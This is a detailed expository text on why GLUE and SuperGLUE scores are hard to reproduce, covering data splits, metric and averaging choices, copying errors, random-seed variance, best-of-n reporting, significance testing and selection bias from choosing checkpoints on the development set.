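The script has to create the MRPC development set from a list of sentence ID pairs. A labelled pair goes into the development set if its two IDs appear together on the list, and into the training set otherwise. This divides the 4,076 labelled pairs into 3,668 for training and 408 for development.

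However, the link to the list is missing from the script. One user got an error message with the advice to split the data manually, and others shared a link to a copy of the list in an unrelated repository. Hugging Face's loader has its own link to the list.

Someone who follows the error message and picks 408 pairs at random will get a development set that shares about 41 pairs with the standard one. A model with 88 percent accuracy would typically score about two points differently on the two sets because of the choice of examples alone.

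"MRPC test score" is also ambiguous. The original test file includes the labels, which the script removes when it prepares the GLUE version, so a researcher can calculate a test score without using the GLUE server.

### Development and test scores on QQP and WNLI

BERT-base has an F1 of about 87 on the QQP development set, according to Hugging Face's *Examples* documentation page, and 71 on the test set, according to the BERT paper. The Hugging Face page lists development scores for all nine GLUE tasks and, for QQP and WNLI, refers readers to the FAQ on the GLUE website for an explanation of such differences.

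The main reason on QQP is that duplicate questions are rarer in the test set. They make up 37 percent of the training pairs, and Wang and colleagues note that the test labels have a different distribution. BERT-large's test scores can be used to estimate how different. Its F1 is 72.1, and its official QQP score of 80.7 is the mean of F1 and accuracy, so its accuracy must be 89.3. It therefore gets 10.7 percent of the pairs wrong. If *TP* is the share of all test pairs that it correctly identifies as duplicates, then

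$$0.721 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + 0.107} \quad\Rightarrow\quad TP \approx 0.138$$

The duplicates that BERT-large missed are among its 10.7 percent of wrong answers, so duplicates must make up between 14 and 25 percent of the test set.

A lower share of duplicates reduces F1 even if the model is just as good at recognising them. Suppose a model finds 90 percent of the duplicates and wrongly accepts 9 percent of the other pairs. If 37 percent of pairs are duplicates, its accuracy is 90.6 and its F1 is 87.7. If 17 percent are, its accuracy is 90.8 but its F1 is only 76.9. An F1 of 87 on the development set is therefore not a 16-point improvement over the BERT paper's test score.

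WNLI's development set contradicts its training set, as described earlier. The label proportions also differ, since the training set is balanced and 65 percent of the test examples are "not entailment". Hugging Face reports a development accuracy of 53.5 percent for BERT-base, or 38 of 71 examples. BERT's official test score is 65.1, but Devlin and colleagues got it by submitting the most common answer for every example, so reproducing it requires no fine-tuning.

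### Non-standard splits

Some researchers split the development set in two, usually so that they can choose a model on one part and report its score on the other. Zhang and colleagues did this with RTE in their study of BERT's optimizer. A score reported this way depends on which examples are in each part.

Suppose a model answers 194 of the 277 RTE development examples correctly, for an accuracy of 70.0%. If the set is split into halves of 139 and 138 examples, and 101 of the correct answers fall in the larger half, the model scores 72.7% on that half and 67.4% on the other. When the split is random, the score on one half typically differs from the score on the full set by about 2.8 points, even though the model's predictions are the same.

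Other researchers take new development data from the training set, as Zhou and colleagues seem to have done for some SuperGLUE tasks. Doing so can also change the fine-tuned model. For example, setting aside a fifth of the RTE training data leaves 1,992 of the 2,490 examples for fine-tuning, so the model gets a fifth fewer updates if the number of epochs is fixed.

Evaluation examples held out from the training set may be easier than the official ones. In QNLI, for example, several questions can come from the same Wikipedia paragraph, so a random held-out slice will probably include paragraphs that also appear in the fine-tuning data.

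Comparisons within a paper remain valid on a non-standard split if every method uses the same one, so Zhang and colleagues could still show that bias correction makes fine-tuning more stable. But their RTE scores aren't directly comparable with scores on all 277 examples. To compare a new model with theirs, a researcher would need to evaluate it on the same half of the data or rerun their method on the full set.

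### Choosing between metrics

The same predictions on the same examples can produce several scores. In one MRPC run in Hugging Face's documentation, a version of BERT-large has an accuracy of 88.2 and an F1 of 92.1, which average 90.2. Any of these could appear in a paper as its MRPC score.

The order of the metrics can cause mistakes too. The same documentation lists F1 before accuracy for MRPC, but accuracy before F1 for QQP. A reader who copies the first number for each task will mix F1 and accuracy scores.

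The choice usually matters less on STS-B and MNLI. BERT-base has a Pearson correlation of 89.70 and a Spearman correlation of 89.37 on the STS-B development set. On MNLI, it scores 83.95 on the matched half, whose texts come from the same genres as the training data, and 84.39 on the mismatched half, whose texts come from other genres. On the test set, BERT-large instead scores higher on the matched half, with 86.7 compared to 85.9.

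SuperGLUE's MultiRC has a much wider gap between its two measures, F1 and exact match. Exact match requires a model to judge every answer option for a question correctly. If a model judges each option correctly 85 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will get a question with five options fully right only 44 percent of the time. ReCoRD also has F1 and exact match, but the choice hardly matters there, since *DeBERTaV3* reports 92.3 F1 and 91.8 exact match for its large model.

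SuperGLUE scores MultiRC by averaging F1 and exact match, on which humans get 81.8 and 51.9. Counting only F1 would raise the overall human score from 89.8 to 91.7, above Vega v2's official 91.3, although Vega v2's average would rise too.

### Six GLUE averages from one set of results

Hugging Face's results for BERT-base include both metrics wherever a task has two, so they can be averaged in different ways.

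| Task | Development score |
|---|---|
| CoLA | 57.29 |
| SST-2 | 93.00 |
| MRPC | 88.85 F1, 83.82 accuracy |
| STS-B | 89.70 Pearson, 89.37 Spearman |
| QQP | 90.72 accuracy, 87.41 F1 |
| MNLI | 83.95 matched, 84.39 mismatched |
| QNLI | 89.04 |
| RTE | 61.01 |
| WNLI | 53.52 |

Under the official GLUE rule, MRPC counts as 86.335, STS-B as 89.535, QQP as 89.065 and MNLI as 84.17. The nine task scores add up to 702.965, so their average is 78.1. Other rules give higher averages.

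| Rule | Average |
|---|---|
| Official rule, all nine tasks | 78.1 |
| Official rule without WNLI | 81.2 |
| No WNLI; accuracy for MRPC and QQP, Pearson for STS-B, matched MNLI only (as in the RoBERTa paper) | 81.1 |
| No WNLI; F1 for MRPC and QQP, Spearman for STS-B, both halves of MNLI as separate tasks (as in the BERT paper) | 81.6 |
| No WNLI; the first number listed for each task | 81.7 |
| No WNLI; the higher metric for MRPC, QQP and STS-B, both halves of MNLI as separate tasks | 82.0 |

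The highest average is 3.9 points above the lowest, and leaving out WNLI accounts for 3.1 of those points. The five averages that exclude WNLI are within a point of one another, but many papers claim improvements of less than a point.

The choice of metric would matter more on the test set because QQP F1 is much lower there. For BERT-large, replacing QQP's F1 of 72.1 with its accuracy of 89.3 would add about two points to an eight-task average.

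### Copying errors

Sometimes the score people try to reproduce did not come from the stated experiment. Codesota, a website that collects published results, ranks DeBERTaV3-large first on its SuperGLUE leaderboard with a score of 91.4. It marks the score as "verified" and cites a table in *DeBERTaV3*. But that table contains development-set scores on eight GLUE tasks, which average 91.37. Only one of those tasks, RTE, is also in SuperGLUE.

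The mistake puts DeBERTaV3-large, a model with 304 million parameters, at 91.4, ahead of Google's ST-MoE-32B, whose real SuperGLUE score is 91.2. Someone who fine-tuned DeBERTaV3-large on SuperGLUE and fell short of 91.4 could spend weeks looking for a fault in the training script.

Another page on the same site, Codesota's *DeBERTa-v3-large*, lists 91.4 for both GLUE and SuperGLUE. Three other scores on the page also differ from the paper's. For SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering test, the page lists an F1 of 91.4 and an exact match of 88.4, while the paper reports 91.5 and 89.0. For CoNLL-2003, a name-recognition test, the page lists 93.4, which is RoBERTa-large's score in the paper; DeBERTaV3-large scored 93.9. The site marks all of these scores as verified too.

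The GLUE table in *DeBERTaV3* also contains two discrepancies. It lists RoBERTa-large's QNLI score as 93.9 instead of the 94.7 reported in the RoBERTa paper, which lowers the model's average from 88.9 to 88.8. It also lists an average of 90.00 for the original DeBERTa, but the eight task scores average 89.9, so either the listed average or one of the task scores must be wrong. Recalculating the average quickly catches this kind of error.

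Instructions can also contain results copied from another run. Hugging Face's *Examples* gives a command for fine-tuning XLNet on STS-B and reports an accuracy of 88.2 and an F1 of 92.1. Neither metric applies to STS-B, because its labels are graded scores. The figures are identical to those for the BERT run on MRPC, including the count of 174 updates. STS-B would have taken 270 updates with the batch size in the command.

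## Random seeds and the reporting of the best run

Two people can use the same pretrained weights, data, metric, script and library version and still get different scores because they used different random seeds. The seed determines the output layer's starting weights, the order of the training examples, and which internal values dropout sets to zero at each update. On tasks with few training examples, changing the seed can change the score as much as using a better pretrained model would.

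### Fine-tuning BERT-large 2,100 times

The best-known measurement of this effect on GLUE comes from Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*. They fine-tuned BERT-large with one fixed recipe (three epochs, batches of 16, 10 percent dropout and a learning rate of 0.00002) and changed only the seeds. Most scripts use a single seed for everything, but Dodge and colleagues used one for the 2,048 starting weights of the output layer and another for the order of the examples, and ran every combination. They used 25 seeds of each kind on MRPC, RTE and CoLA, for 625 runs per task, and 15 of each on the larger SST-2, for 225 runs.

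They compared their best run on each task with published development scores.

| Model | MRPC | RTE | CoLA | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, as listed in the RoBERTa paper | 88.0 | 70.4 | 60.6 | 93.2 |
| BERT-large, best run of Dodge and colleagues | 91.4 | 77.3 | 67.6 | 95.1 |
| XLNet | 89.2 | 83.8 | 63.6 | 95.6 |
| RoBERTa | 90.9 | 86.6 | 68.0 | 96.4 |
| ALBERT | 90.9 | 89.2 | 71.4 | 96.9 |

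The best run scored seven points above the earlier BERT result on both RTE and CoLA. On RTE, it classified 214 sentence pairs correctly instead of 195. On CoLA, BERT-large overtook XLNet and came within half a point of RoBERTa without any improvement to the model or the recipe.

Dodge and colleagues also concluded that BERT had beaten all three newer models on MRPC, but the scores they compared use different metrics. BERT's score is the average of accuracy and F1, while RoBERTa's 90.9 is accuracy alone. In the BERT-large run from Hugging Face's documentation, the average was two points higher than the accuracy, so the best BERT run probably had an accuracy of about 89.5, below RoBERTa's. The table also compares the best of hundreds of BERT runs with the median of five RoBERTa runs. Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that the newer models would probably gain from many runs too.

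To separate the two sources of chance, they held one seed fixed, measured the standard deviation across the other, and averaged the results.

| Standard deviation, in points | MRPC | RTE | CoLA | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output-layer weights fixed, order varied | 5.8 | 6.6 | 9.0 | 0.28 |
| Order fixed, output-layer weights varied | 5.9 | 6.7 | 9.5 | 0.24 |
| Both varied | 6.1 | 6.9 | 10.1 | 0.28 |

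The output layer's starting weights and the order of the training examples contribute about equally to the spread in scores, even though the output layer holds only 0.0006 percent of the model's weights. Fixing either one barely narrows the spread. On RTE, it reduces the variance by less than a tenth, so most of the variation depends on the combination of the two. Starting weights that do well with one order may do badly with another.

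Some seeds may still be better than others on average. Dodge and colleagues compared the best and worst seed of each kind on each task and found a statistically significant difference in all eight comparisons. This test overstates significance because they picked the two extremes after seeing the results. After a strict correction for the 300 possible pairs among 25 seeds, only two of the eight differences remain significant.

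Their stronger evidence is that one set of starting weights, from seed 12, ranked first on CoLA and RTE, second on MRPC and third on SST-2. If the rankings on the four tasks were unrelated, some seed would do that well in only about one in 200 such experiments. But a seed number is useful only with the software that turns it into weights. Zhou and colleagues tested the popular belief that 42 is a lucky seed and found no evidence for it across their 13 tasks.

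Dodge and colleagues also showed how to find a high-scoring run with less computation. Researchers can often identify bad runs early, within half an epoch on CoLA, so they can start many runs and drop the weakest. On MRPC, with enough computing time for 20 full runs, the best plan was to start 41, train each for 30 percent of a full run, and finish only the 11 most promising. A paper that used this plan but reported only the finished runs would understate the number of attempts by 30.

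### The expected best of n runs

Best-of-n reporting means giving the highest score among *n* runs. The resulting increase depends on *n* and on the distribution of single-run scores. Let *F(v)* be the probability that one run scores *v* or less. The best of *n* independent runs is at most *v* only if all of them are, which has probability *F(v)ⁿ*. If the scores have density *f*, differentiating gives the density of the best score, and its expected value is

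$$E[\text{best of } n] = \int v \; n\, f(v)\, F(v)^{n-1}\, dv$$

For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this simplifies to

$$E[\text{best of } n] = \mu + c_n\,\sigma$$

where *cₙ* depends only on the number of runs. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, give 1.163 for five runs and 1.539 for ten. The other values below come from the same integral.

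| Runs | *cₙ* | Expected gain over the mean if σ is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 |
| 625 | 3.10 | 6.2 |

Suppose a new method is exactly as good as its baseline and both have a standard deviation of 2 points. If a paper compares the best of ten runs of the new method with the baseline's mean, the expected apparent improvement is 3.1 points. Someone who then reruns the new method once will typically score about 3 points below the reported result, even if they do everything correctly.

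The formula also shows that the 77.3 on RTE is about what luck alone would produce in 625 runs. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with corrected Adam, BERT-large averaged 69.5 on RTE with a standard deviation of 2.5. For a normal distribution with those values, the expected best of 625 runs is 69.5 + 3.10 × 2.5, or 77.3. The exact match is a coincidence, since the two studies used different recipes and Zhang and colleagues scored on half the development set.

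Researchers don't know the true distribution and have to estimate the expected best from the runs they have. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed replacing *F* with the observed distribution. With *B* scores sorted from lowest to highest, the estimate is a weighted average:

$$\hat E[\text{best of } n] = \sum_{j=1}^{B}\left[\left(\frac{j}{B}\right)^n - \left(\frac{j-1}{B}\right)^n\right] v_{(j)}$$

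Suppose five runs on COPA score 66, 68, 70, 72 and 74. One way to estimate the expected best score of two runs is to average these scores with weights of 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, which gives 71.6. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang et al., 2020) proves that this method gives values that are too low on average, because it draws runs with replacement and can count the same run twice. Averaging the higher score over all ten pairs of different runs removes the bias and gives 72.0. For the best of five, the biased method gives 73.2, while the unbiased method gives 74, the best score in the only set of five different runs.

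The bias can reverse a comparison. In one simulation with 25 runs per model, Tang and colleagues found that the biased estimate ranked the worse of two text classifiers higher for budgets of 20 to 25 runs. They also tested the usual way of calculating a margin of error, resampling the observed scores many times. With 50 runs, intervals meant to contain the true expected best score 95 percent of the time did so only about 70 percent of the time by *n* = 20. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) later introduced confidence bands that keep their stated coverage even with few runs.

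The 2019 paper recommends plotting the expected best score for every budget from one run upwards, because the model that scores best can depend on the budget. In an experiment with randomly chosen hyperparameters on a sentiment task, logistic regression, a much simpler method, beat a convolutional neural network for budgets of up to ten runs, but the network did better with larger budgets. Researchers who tried five settings could therefore reach the opposite conclusion about these models from researchers who tried fifty, even if both groups reported their results honestly.

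### When some runs fail

The formula that assumes normally distributed scores is unreliable on the tasks where the choice of seed matters most. In the experiments with BERT-large, some runs on MRPC, RTE and CoLA failed. On MRPC and RTE, the distribution of scores had two clear peaks, one for failed runs and one for successful runs.

Suppose half the runs on RTE fail and score 53, while the other half average 70 with a standard deviation of 2. Over all runs, the mean is 61.5 and the standard deviation is 8.6. The table compares the true expected best score with the one the normal formula gives for that mean and standard deviation.

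| Runs | True expected best | Normal formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5 | 61.5 |
| 2 | 66.0 | 66.4 |
| 5 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| 10 | 72.2 | 74.8 |
| 20 | 73.0 | 77.6 |

The true value rises steeply at first, because each extra run halves the chance that all of them fail, which is 1 in 32 with five runs. After that it rises slowly, because further gains come only from higher scores within the upper peak, whose standard deviation is 2. The normal formula assumes that the overall standard deviation of 8.6 points is spread evenly above and below the mean, so it predicts scores that hardly any run could reach.

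Taking the best of five runs on an unstable task therefore removes failed runs, which most people would want, and also picks the luckiest of the successful ones. In this example, removing failed runs accounts for nearly all of the gain. With a recipe that never fails, the gain comes entirely from picking the luckiest run.

### Whether lucky seeds stay lucky

A run may score high on the development set because it produced a better model or because its mistakes happened to fall outside those examples. The second possibility is easy to confuse with sampling error, which is uncertainty about how a model would do on new examples of the same kind. RoBERTa's 86.6 percent on 277 RTE pairs has a standard error of √(0.866 × 0.134 / 277), or about 2.0 points. This estimates how much one fixed model's score would vary across different samples of 277 pairs. It can't explain why two runs differ on the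 same 277 pairs.

The two kinds of variation are related, however. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, derived a simple approximation for tasks with two labels. If the error rate is *e* and the test set has *n* examples, the variance between runs is about

$$\mathrm{Var} \approx \frac{e}{2n}$$

The formula assumes that all runs would score about equally well on unlimited test data and that they are calibrated as a group, meaning that if 70 percent of runs predict "yes" for each of a set of questions, "yes" is correct for about 70 percent of those questions. Jordan tested the formula on 511 two-label tasks made from a collection of small images, and it predicted the spread almost perfectly.

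For RoBERTa on RTE, the formula gives √(0.134 / 554), or 1.6 points, close to the 1.5 that Bui and colleagues measured over ten seeds. It is less accurate on SST-2, where the best BERT-large run had an error rate of 4.9 percent. That implies a standard deviation of at least 0.5 points, but the measured value was 0.28. Fine-tuned models share their pretrained weights, so they may agree with one another more than the formula assumes.

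Jordan fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each on MRPC and scored every model on two separate sets of examples to test whether seeds that produced high scores on one set also did so on the other.

| | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation on the test set | 0.80 | 2.24 |
| Estimated standard deviation on unlimited data | 0.21 | 2.08 |

For BERT-base, real differences in quality account for only about 7 percent of the variance. The top 15 percent of seeds on the validation set were 0.09 points better than average on the test set, so picking the best seed would have been almost useless. For BERT-large, the figure is about 86 percent, and Jordan concludes that running it several times and keeping the best run is worthwhile. Much of the benefit probably comes from avoiding failed runs, which do badly on any set of examples. The experiment doesn't show how much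 benefit remains when those runs are excluded.

Bajgar and colleagues give a formula for the gain on new data. If a researcher picks the best of *n* runs on one set and reports its score on another, the expected score is

$$\mu_{\text{test}} + \rho\, c_n\, \sigma_{\text{test}}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of scores. They measured rank correlations of 0.10 for an image classifier and 0.18 for a reading-comprehension model when only chance factors varied. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten would then gain 0.3 to 0.6 points on the test set instead of 3.1. When they also varied the reading model's hyperparameters, the correlation rose to 0.83. A good learning rate helps on new examples too, while a good seed often doesn't.

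### How small a difference GLUE can detect

Two models scored on the same examples usually share most of their mistakes, so comparing their separate standard errors is wasteful. The standard alternative, McNemar's test, uses only the examples on which exactly one model is right. If the first model alone is right on *b* examples and the second alone on *c*, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

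and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5 percent level.

McNemar's test can be applied roughly to the attempt to reproduce RoBERTa. The reported RTE score of 86.6 and the reproduced 84.8 differ by five sentence pairs. Zhou and colleagues found that two of their RTE runs gave the same answer on 92.8 percent of pairs on average, so two typical runs disagree on about 20. If the original model and the reproduction also disagree on about 20, the statistic is about 5² / 20 = 1.25, which is far from significant. With 28 disagreements, one model would have to be correct on 20 and the other on 8, a difference of 4.3 points, for the result to be significant.

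Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference, and researchers usually aim for at least 80 percent. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), Card, Henderson and colleagues estimated the smallest improvement over the best model of May 2020 that each GLUE test set could detect with that power. They compared these estimates with the average improvement in papers that claimed a new record.

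| Task | Smallest detectable improvement | Average claimed improvement |
|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QNLI | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| MNLI (matched) | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| MNLI (mismatched) | 0.68 | 1.29 |
| QQP | 0.11 | 0.36 |

The typical improvement claimed on WNLI, MRPC and SST-2 was too small to be confirmed with their test sets. Card and colleagues suggested expanding MRPC and SST-2 or retiring them. They estimated that 46 percent of the past comparisons they collected had adequate statistical power and about 51 percent would have been statistically significant. Most of the papers did not report a significance test.

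Low power also exaggerates the differences that reach significance. On MRPC, an observed improvement must be at least about 1.1 points to be significant. A method with a true advantage of 0.63 points can therefore reach significance only if chance makes its observed advantage nearly twice as large, and the next person to try the method will probably see a smaller gain.

These figures are for the private test sets. RTE's test set has 3,000 pairs, almost eleven times as many as the 277 in its development set, on which most papers report their scores. If two models disagreed on a tenth of those 277 pairs, one would need a true advantage of about 5 points to have an 80 percent chance of a significant result.

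### Variation beyond the seed

McNemar's test compares two trained models, but a paper usually makes a claim about two methods. Evaluating that claim also requires considering other runs and the choice of training data and hyperparameters. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of each source of variation on five problems, including BERT on RTE and SST-2. They varied each source 200 times while holding the others fixed. To vary the data, they drew new training sets from the available examples and tested on the rest.

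The choice of data caused the most variation. Starting weights generally contributed less than half as much variance. The order of examples and repeated hyperparameter searches each contributed about as much as the starting weights. A mean over many seeds on the fixed GLUE split therefore leaves out the largest source of uncertainty.

Adding more seeds has a limit too. If every run uses the same hyperparameters from one search, the scores share whatever luck that search had. With variance *V* per run and an average correlation ρ between runs, the variance of a mean over *k* runs is

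$$\frac{V}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho V$$

Averaging over more runs reduces the variance of the estimated score, but never below ρ*V*, where *V* is the variance of a single run's score and ρ is the correlation between runs. On RTE, Bouthillier and colleagues found that averaging 100 runs that differed only in their starting weights was about as precise as averaging two repetitions of the entire experiment, including the hyperparameter search. Varying everything except the hyperparameters was much more precise and took no extra computation. A hundred complete repetitions took 1,070 hours, compared with 21 hours for a hundred runs after a single search.

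Researchers have simulated how often common ways of comparing two methods lead to the wrong conclusion. Comparing one run of each method and requiring a lead as large as a typical published improvement produced false discoveries about 10 percent of the time and missed about 75 percent of real improvements. Averaging 50 runs with the same threshold reduced false discoveries to under 5 percent but missed about 90 percent of real improvements, because the threshold didn't shrink as the averages became more precise.

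They propose pairing the runs and counting how often method A beats method B. They accept A as better if its share of wins is reliably above one half and could plausibly exceed 75 percent. With this rule, false discoveries stayed at about 5 percent and missed improvements fell to about 30 percent. The 75 percent threshold is a convention that they leave each research community to settle.

### Same score, different answers

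Runs whose scores have a small standard deviation may still answer different questions correctly. For example, two models that are each right on a different half of the examples both score 50 percent but disagree on every example. *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning* (Du and Nguyen, 2023) compares the spread of scores with the share of examples on which two runs disagree. The table gives its results for ten runs of BERT-large with corrected Adam and five epochs.

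| Task | Mean score | Standard deviation | Average disagreement between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (accuracy) | 71.3 | 1.8 | 13.8% |
| MRPC (F1) | 89.3 | 1.2 | 9.1% |
| CoLA (Matthews correlation) | 64.5 | 5.5 | 7.9% |

On RTE, scores typically vary by less than two points between seeds, but almost one answer in seven changes. Most of these changes cancel out because new errors are offset by new correct answers. The runs are still far from independent, since two unrelated models with 71.3 percent accuracy would disagree on 41 percent of the sentence pairs.

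The spread of scores can also mislead readers about whether a method makes training more stable. Du and Nguyen tested Mixout, which randomly swaps parts of the model back to their pretrained state during fine-tuning. On MRPC, its scores had a standard deviation of 0.7, the smallest of the five methods they compared, but its runs disagreed on 8.8 percent of examples, a higher rate than for three of the other four methods. They recommend reporting a second measure, especially when the scores look stable.

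Scores can differ much more between runs on examples unlike the training data than on ordinary test examples. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) describes earlier work on artificial tasks in which every network scored above 99 percent on ordinary test examples. On examples built differently, the same networks scored from nearly 0 to over 90 percent. The paper itself found large variation of this kind among BERT models trained on natural language, despite similar ordinary test scores. Someone who reproduces a GLUE score exactly may therefore have a model that behaves differently from the original on other kinds of examples.

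### How papers use seeds

*We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) classifies 85 papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP research, by how they use random seeds.

| Use of seeds | Papers | Bethard's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best model | 12 | Safe |
| Building an ensemble | 13 | Safe |
| Measuring sensitivity to the seed | 12 | Safe |
| One fixed seed | 24 | Risky |
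| Comparing methods by varying only the seed | 24 | Risky |

More than half the papers fall into the two risky groups. The true share of papers that use one fixed seed is probably higher, because Bethard searched for the phrase "random seed" and so missed papers that don't contain it.

Bethard's objection to a single fixed seed is convincing. Authors often fix the seed to make their results reproducible, but the same seed can give different results on other hardware, and one run doesn't show how much scores vary. Bethard also objects to varying only the seed, because this covers only a small part of what a method can do, and a fair comparison would vary the hyperparameters too. Bouthillier and colleagues' results support this. But varying only the seed is reasonable when the claim concerns one fixed recipe, and anyone planning to repeat that recipe needs to know how much its scores vary between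 seeds.

Bethard also recommends tuning the seed like any other hyperparameter and argues that leaving it untuned underestimates a model's performance. Jordan's results contradict this for stable training. The top BERT-base seeds on MRPC had almost no advantage on new examples, so tuning the seed would have raised the reported score without improving the model. The advice makes more sense for BERT-large, where some seeds really are worse.

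Reproductions use best-of-n reporting too. Richard Wang fine-tuned ELECTRA-small, a compact encoder, and compared its GLUE test set results with those in the ELECTRA paper in a post on the fast.ai forum. He used no ensembles or task-specific tricks, but reported the best of ten trained models.

| Model | CoLA | MRPC | STS-B | RTE | Average of eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-small, paper | 54.6 | 83.7 | 80.3 | 60.8 | 78.0 |
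| Wang's reproduction | 52.8 | 84.5 | 83.6 | 65.2 | 79.2 |
| ELECTRA-small++, paper | 55.6 | 84.9 | 84.6 | 63.6 | 79.7 |

Wang concluded that the script scored slightly higher than the paper reported. Choosing from ten runs probably helped, but if he chose by development-set score, the gain was smaller than the normal formula predicts. The comparison is fair only if the ELECTRA team selected its models in a similar way.

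A larger doubt is which weights Wang used, because he wasn't sure whether he had downloaded ELECTRA-small or the stronger ELECTRA-small++. His reproduction scored 1.2 points above the published average for ELECTRA-small and 0.5 points below the one for ELECTRA-small++. Stating the number of runs at least lets readers allow for the selection of the best one, which they can't do when a paper gives only a single score.

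### Mean, median, best or every score

Suppose ten runs on RTE score 53, 53, 68, 69, 70, 70, 71, 71, 72 and 74. The mean is 67.1, the median is 70 and the best is 74. Any of these figures would be an accurate summary if labelled, but they are very different targets for someone trying to reproduce the result.

The mean is the expected score of a single new run, and it includes the two failures. It is also lower than the score of every successful run, so a reader who gets 70 may think they have beaten the paper. The median is closer to a typical successful run and changes little when a few runs fail. It can therefore hide failures, since it would still be 70 if the two failed runs had scored 68. Once more than half the runs fail, the median drops to the level of guessing.

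The best score is the least useful for predicting the result of a new run. Bajgar and colleagues point out that reporting it amounts to claiming that a model once reached that score, which no number of worse replications can disprove. It also favors researchers with the resources for more runs. When they varied the hyperparameters of their reading-comprehension model, the expected test score of the best run rose from 61.3 with one run to 63.3 with five and 63.5 with twenty.

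Bajgar and colleagues do see a good reason to care about the best run. A company that needs one classifier can train several and deploy the one with the highest validation score. The mean then underestimates the performance it will get, since it includes models nobody would use. They recommend reporting the expected best of a stated number of runs, estimated from a larger number of runs and scored on data that wasn't used to choose the best. They used *n* = 5 because someone could train five of their models overnight. The mean or median is more useful to a company that has to retrain for every customer and can do only one run each time.

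Authors who publish every score don't have to guess what readers need. Dodge and colleagues released the results of all 2,100 runs. For a paper with ten runs per task, the list would take one line in an appendix. From the ten scores above, a reader can see that two runs failed and calculate the mean, the median, or the expected best of three, which is about 71.9.

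## Choosing and reporting on the same development set

Publishing the score of every run, as Dodge and colleagues did, can still hide the selection of a checkpoint within each run. Many training scripts keep the best checkpoint, so a single run's score may already be the highest of ten or twenty. If the script selects the checkpoint on the development set and the paper reports scores on the same set, the published score will tend to be too high, even if it is a mean over many seeds with none left out.

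### How the bias arises

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model on RTE with six combinations of learning rate and batch size. Each run lasts ten epochs, and the researcher scores the model on the 277 development pairs after every epoch. The researcher then keeps the highest-scoring of the 60 checkpoints and publishes its score.

Each score is the checkpoint's true accuracy, meaning its accuracy on unlimited new examples, plus an error that depends on which 277 pairs are in the development set. For a checkpoint picked in advance, the error is about as likely to be negative as positive. The winning checkpoint, however, probably won partly because its error was positive. That advantage disappears on new examples, and the expected drop in score is the selection bias.

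Its size is easy to estimate if all the checkpoints are equally accurate. Let *d* be the share of examples on which exactly one of two checkpoints is right, and let *N* be the number of examples. The difference between the two scores then has a variance of *d*/*N*, so each checkpoint varies around their shared level with a standard deviation of √(*d*/2*N*). The highest of *n* scores is too high by about

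$$\text{bias} \approx c_n\sqrt{\frac{d}{2N}}$$

where *cₙ* is the constant from the formula for the best of *n* runs. The table assumes that *d* is 8 percent.

| Task | Development examples | Bias with 10 checkpoints | Bias with 60 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB | 56 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RTE | 277 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| MRPC | 408 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| MNLI (matched) | 9,815 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

In practice the bias is often smaller, because many checkpoints are clearly too weak to be selected. Choosing a checkpoint by its development score is sensible, since it avoids bad learning rates and overtrained models. But it is a mistake to treat the selected checkpoint's score as an estimate of how the model will do on new data.

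Averaging over seeds doesn't remove the bias, because every seed's score contains it. RoBERTa's published medians contain it too, since Liu and colleagues used the development score to decide when to stop each run.

The bias does not cancel out when a paper compares two methods. A method gains more from it if its scores fluctuate more from epoch to epoch or if the researcher tried more settings for it.

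### Halving the RTE development set

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Parameter-Efficient Tuning*, measured how much different fine-tuning methods gain from this practice. They compared full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-base with four parameter-efficient methods. Adapters are small layers inserted into the model, and prefix tuning trains extra vectors placed before the input at every layer. LoRA learns a compact correction to the weight matrices, and BitFit trains only the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds.

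They split RTE's development set into halves and always reported accuracy on the second half. They chose the checkpoint on that same half in one condition and on the first half in the other. Training lasted up to 50 epochs and stopped early if the score had not improved for ten epochs. The table shows mean accuracy over 20 runs, with checkpoints also chosen by accuracy.

| Method | Chosen on the other half | Chosen on the reporting half | Gain |
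|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 79.28 | 79.62 | 0.3 |
| Adapters | 76.55 | 78.42 | 1.9 |
| LoRA | 75.11 | 77.70 | 2.6 |
| BitFit | 66.76 | 68.20 | 1.4 |
| Prefix tuning | 57.84 | 67.19 | 9.4 |

Full fine-tuning gained almost nothing from choosing and reporting on the same development set, while the parameter-efficient methods gained more and so looked closer to it than they were. Full fine-tuning's lead over LoRA shrank from 4.2 points to 1.9, and its lead over adapters shrank from 2.7 to 1.2.

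Some of these gains are uncertain even with 20 runs. If the two conditions used independent runs, the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points for LoRA, 2.8 for prefix tuning and 4.2 for BitFit. Only the prefix-tuning gain is clearly larger than chance would explain. The LoRA gain is borderline, but it is about the size the formula predicts for ten checkpoints and 138 pairs.

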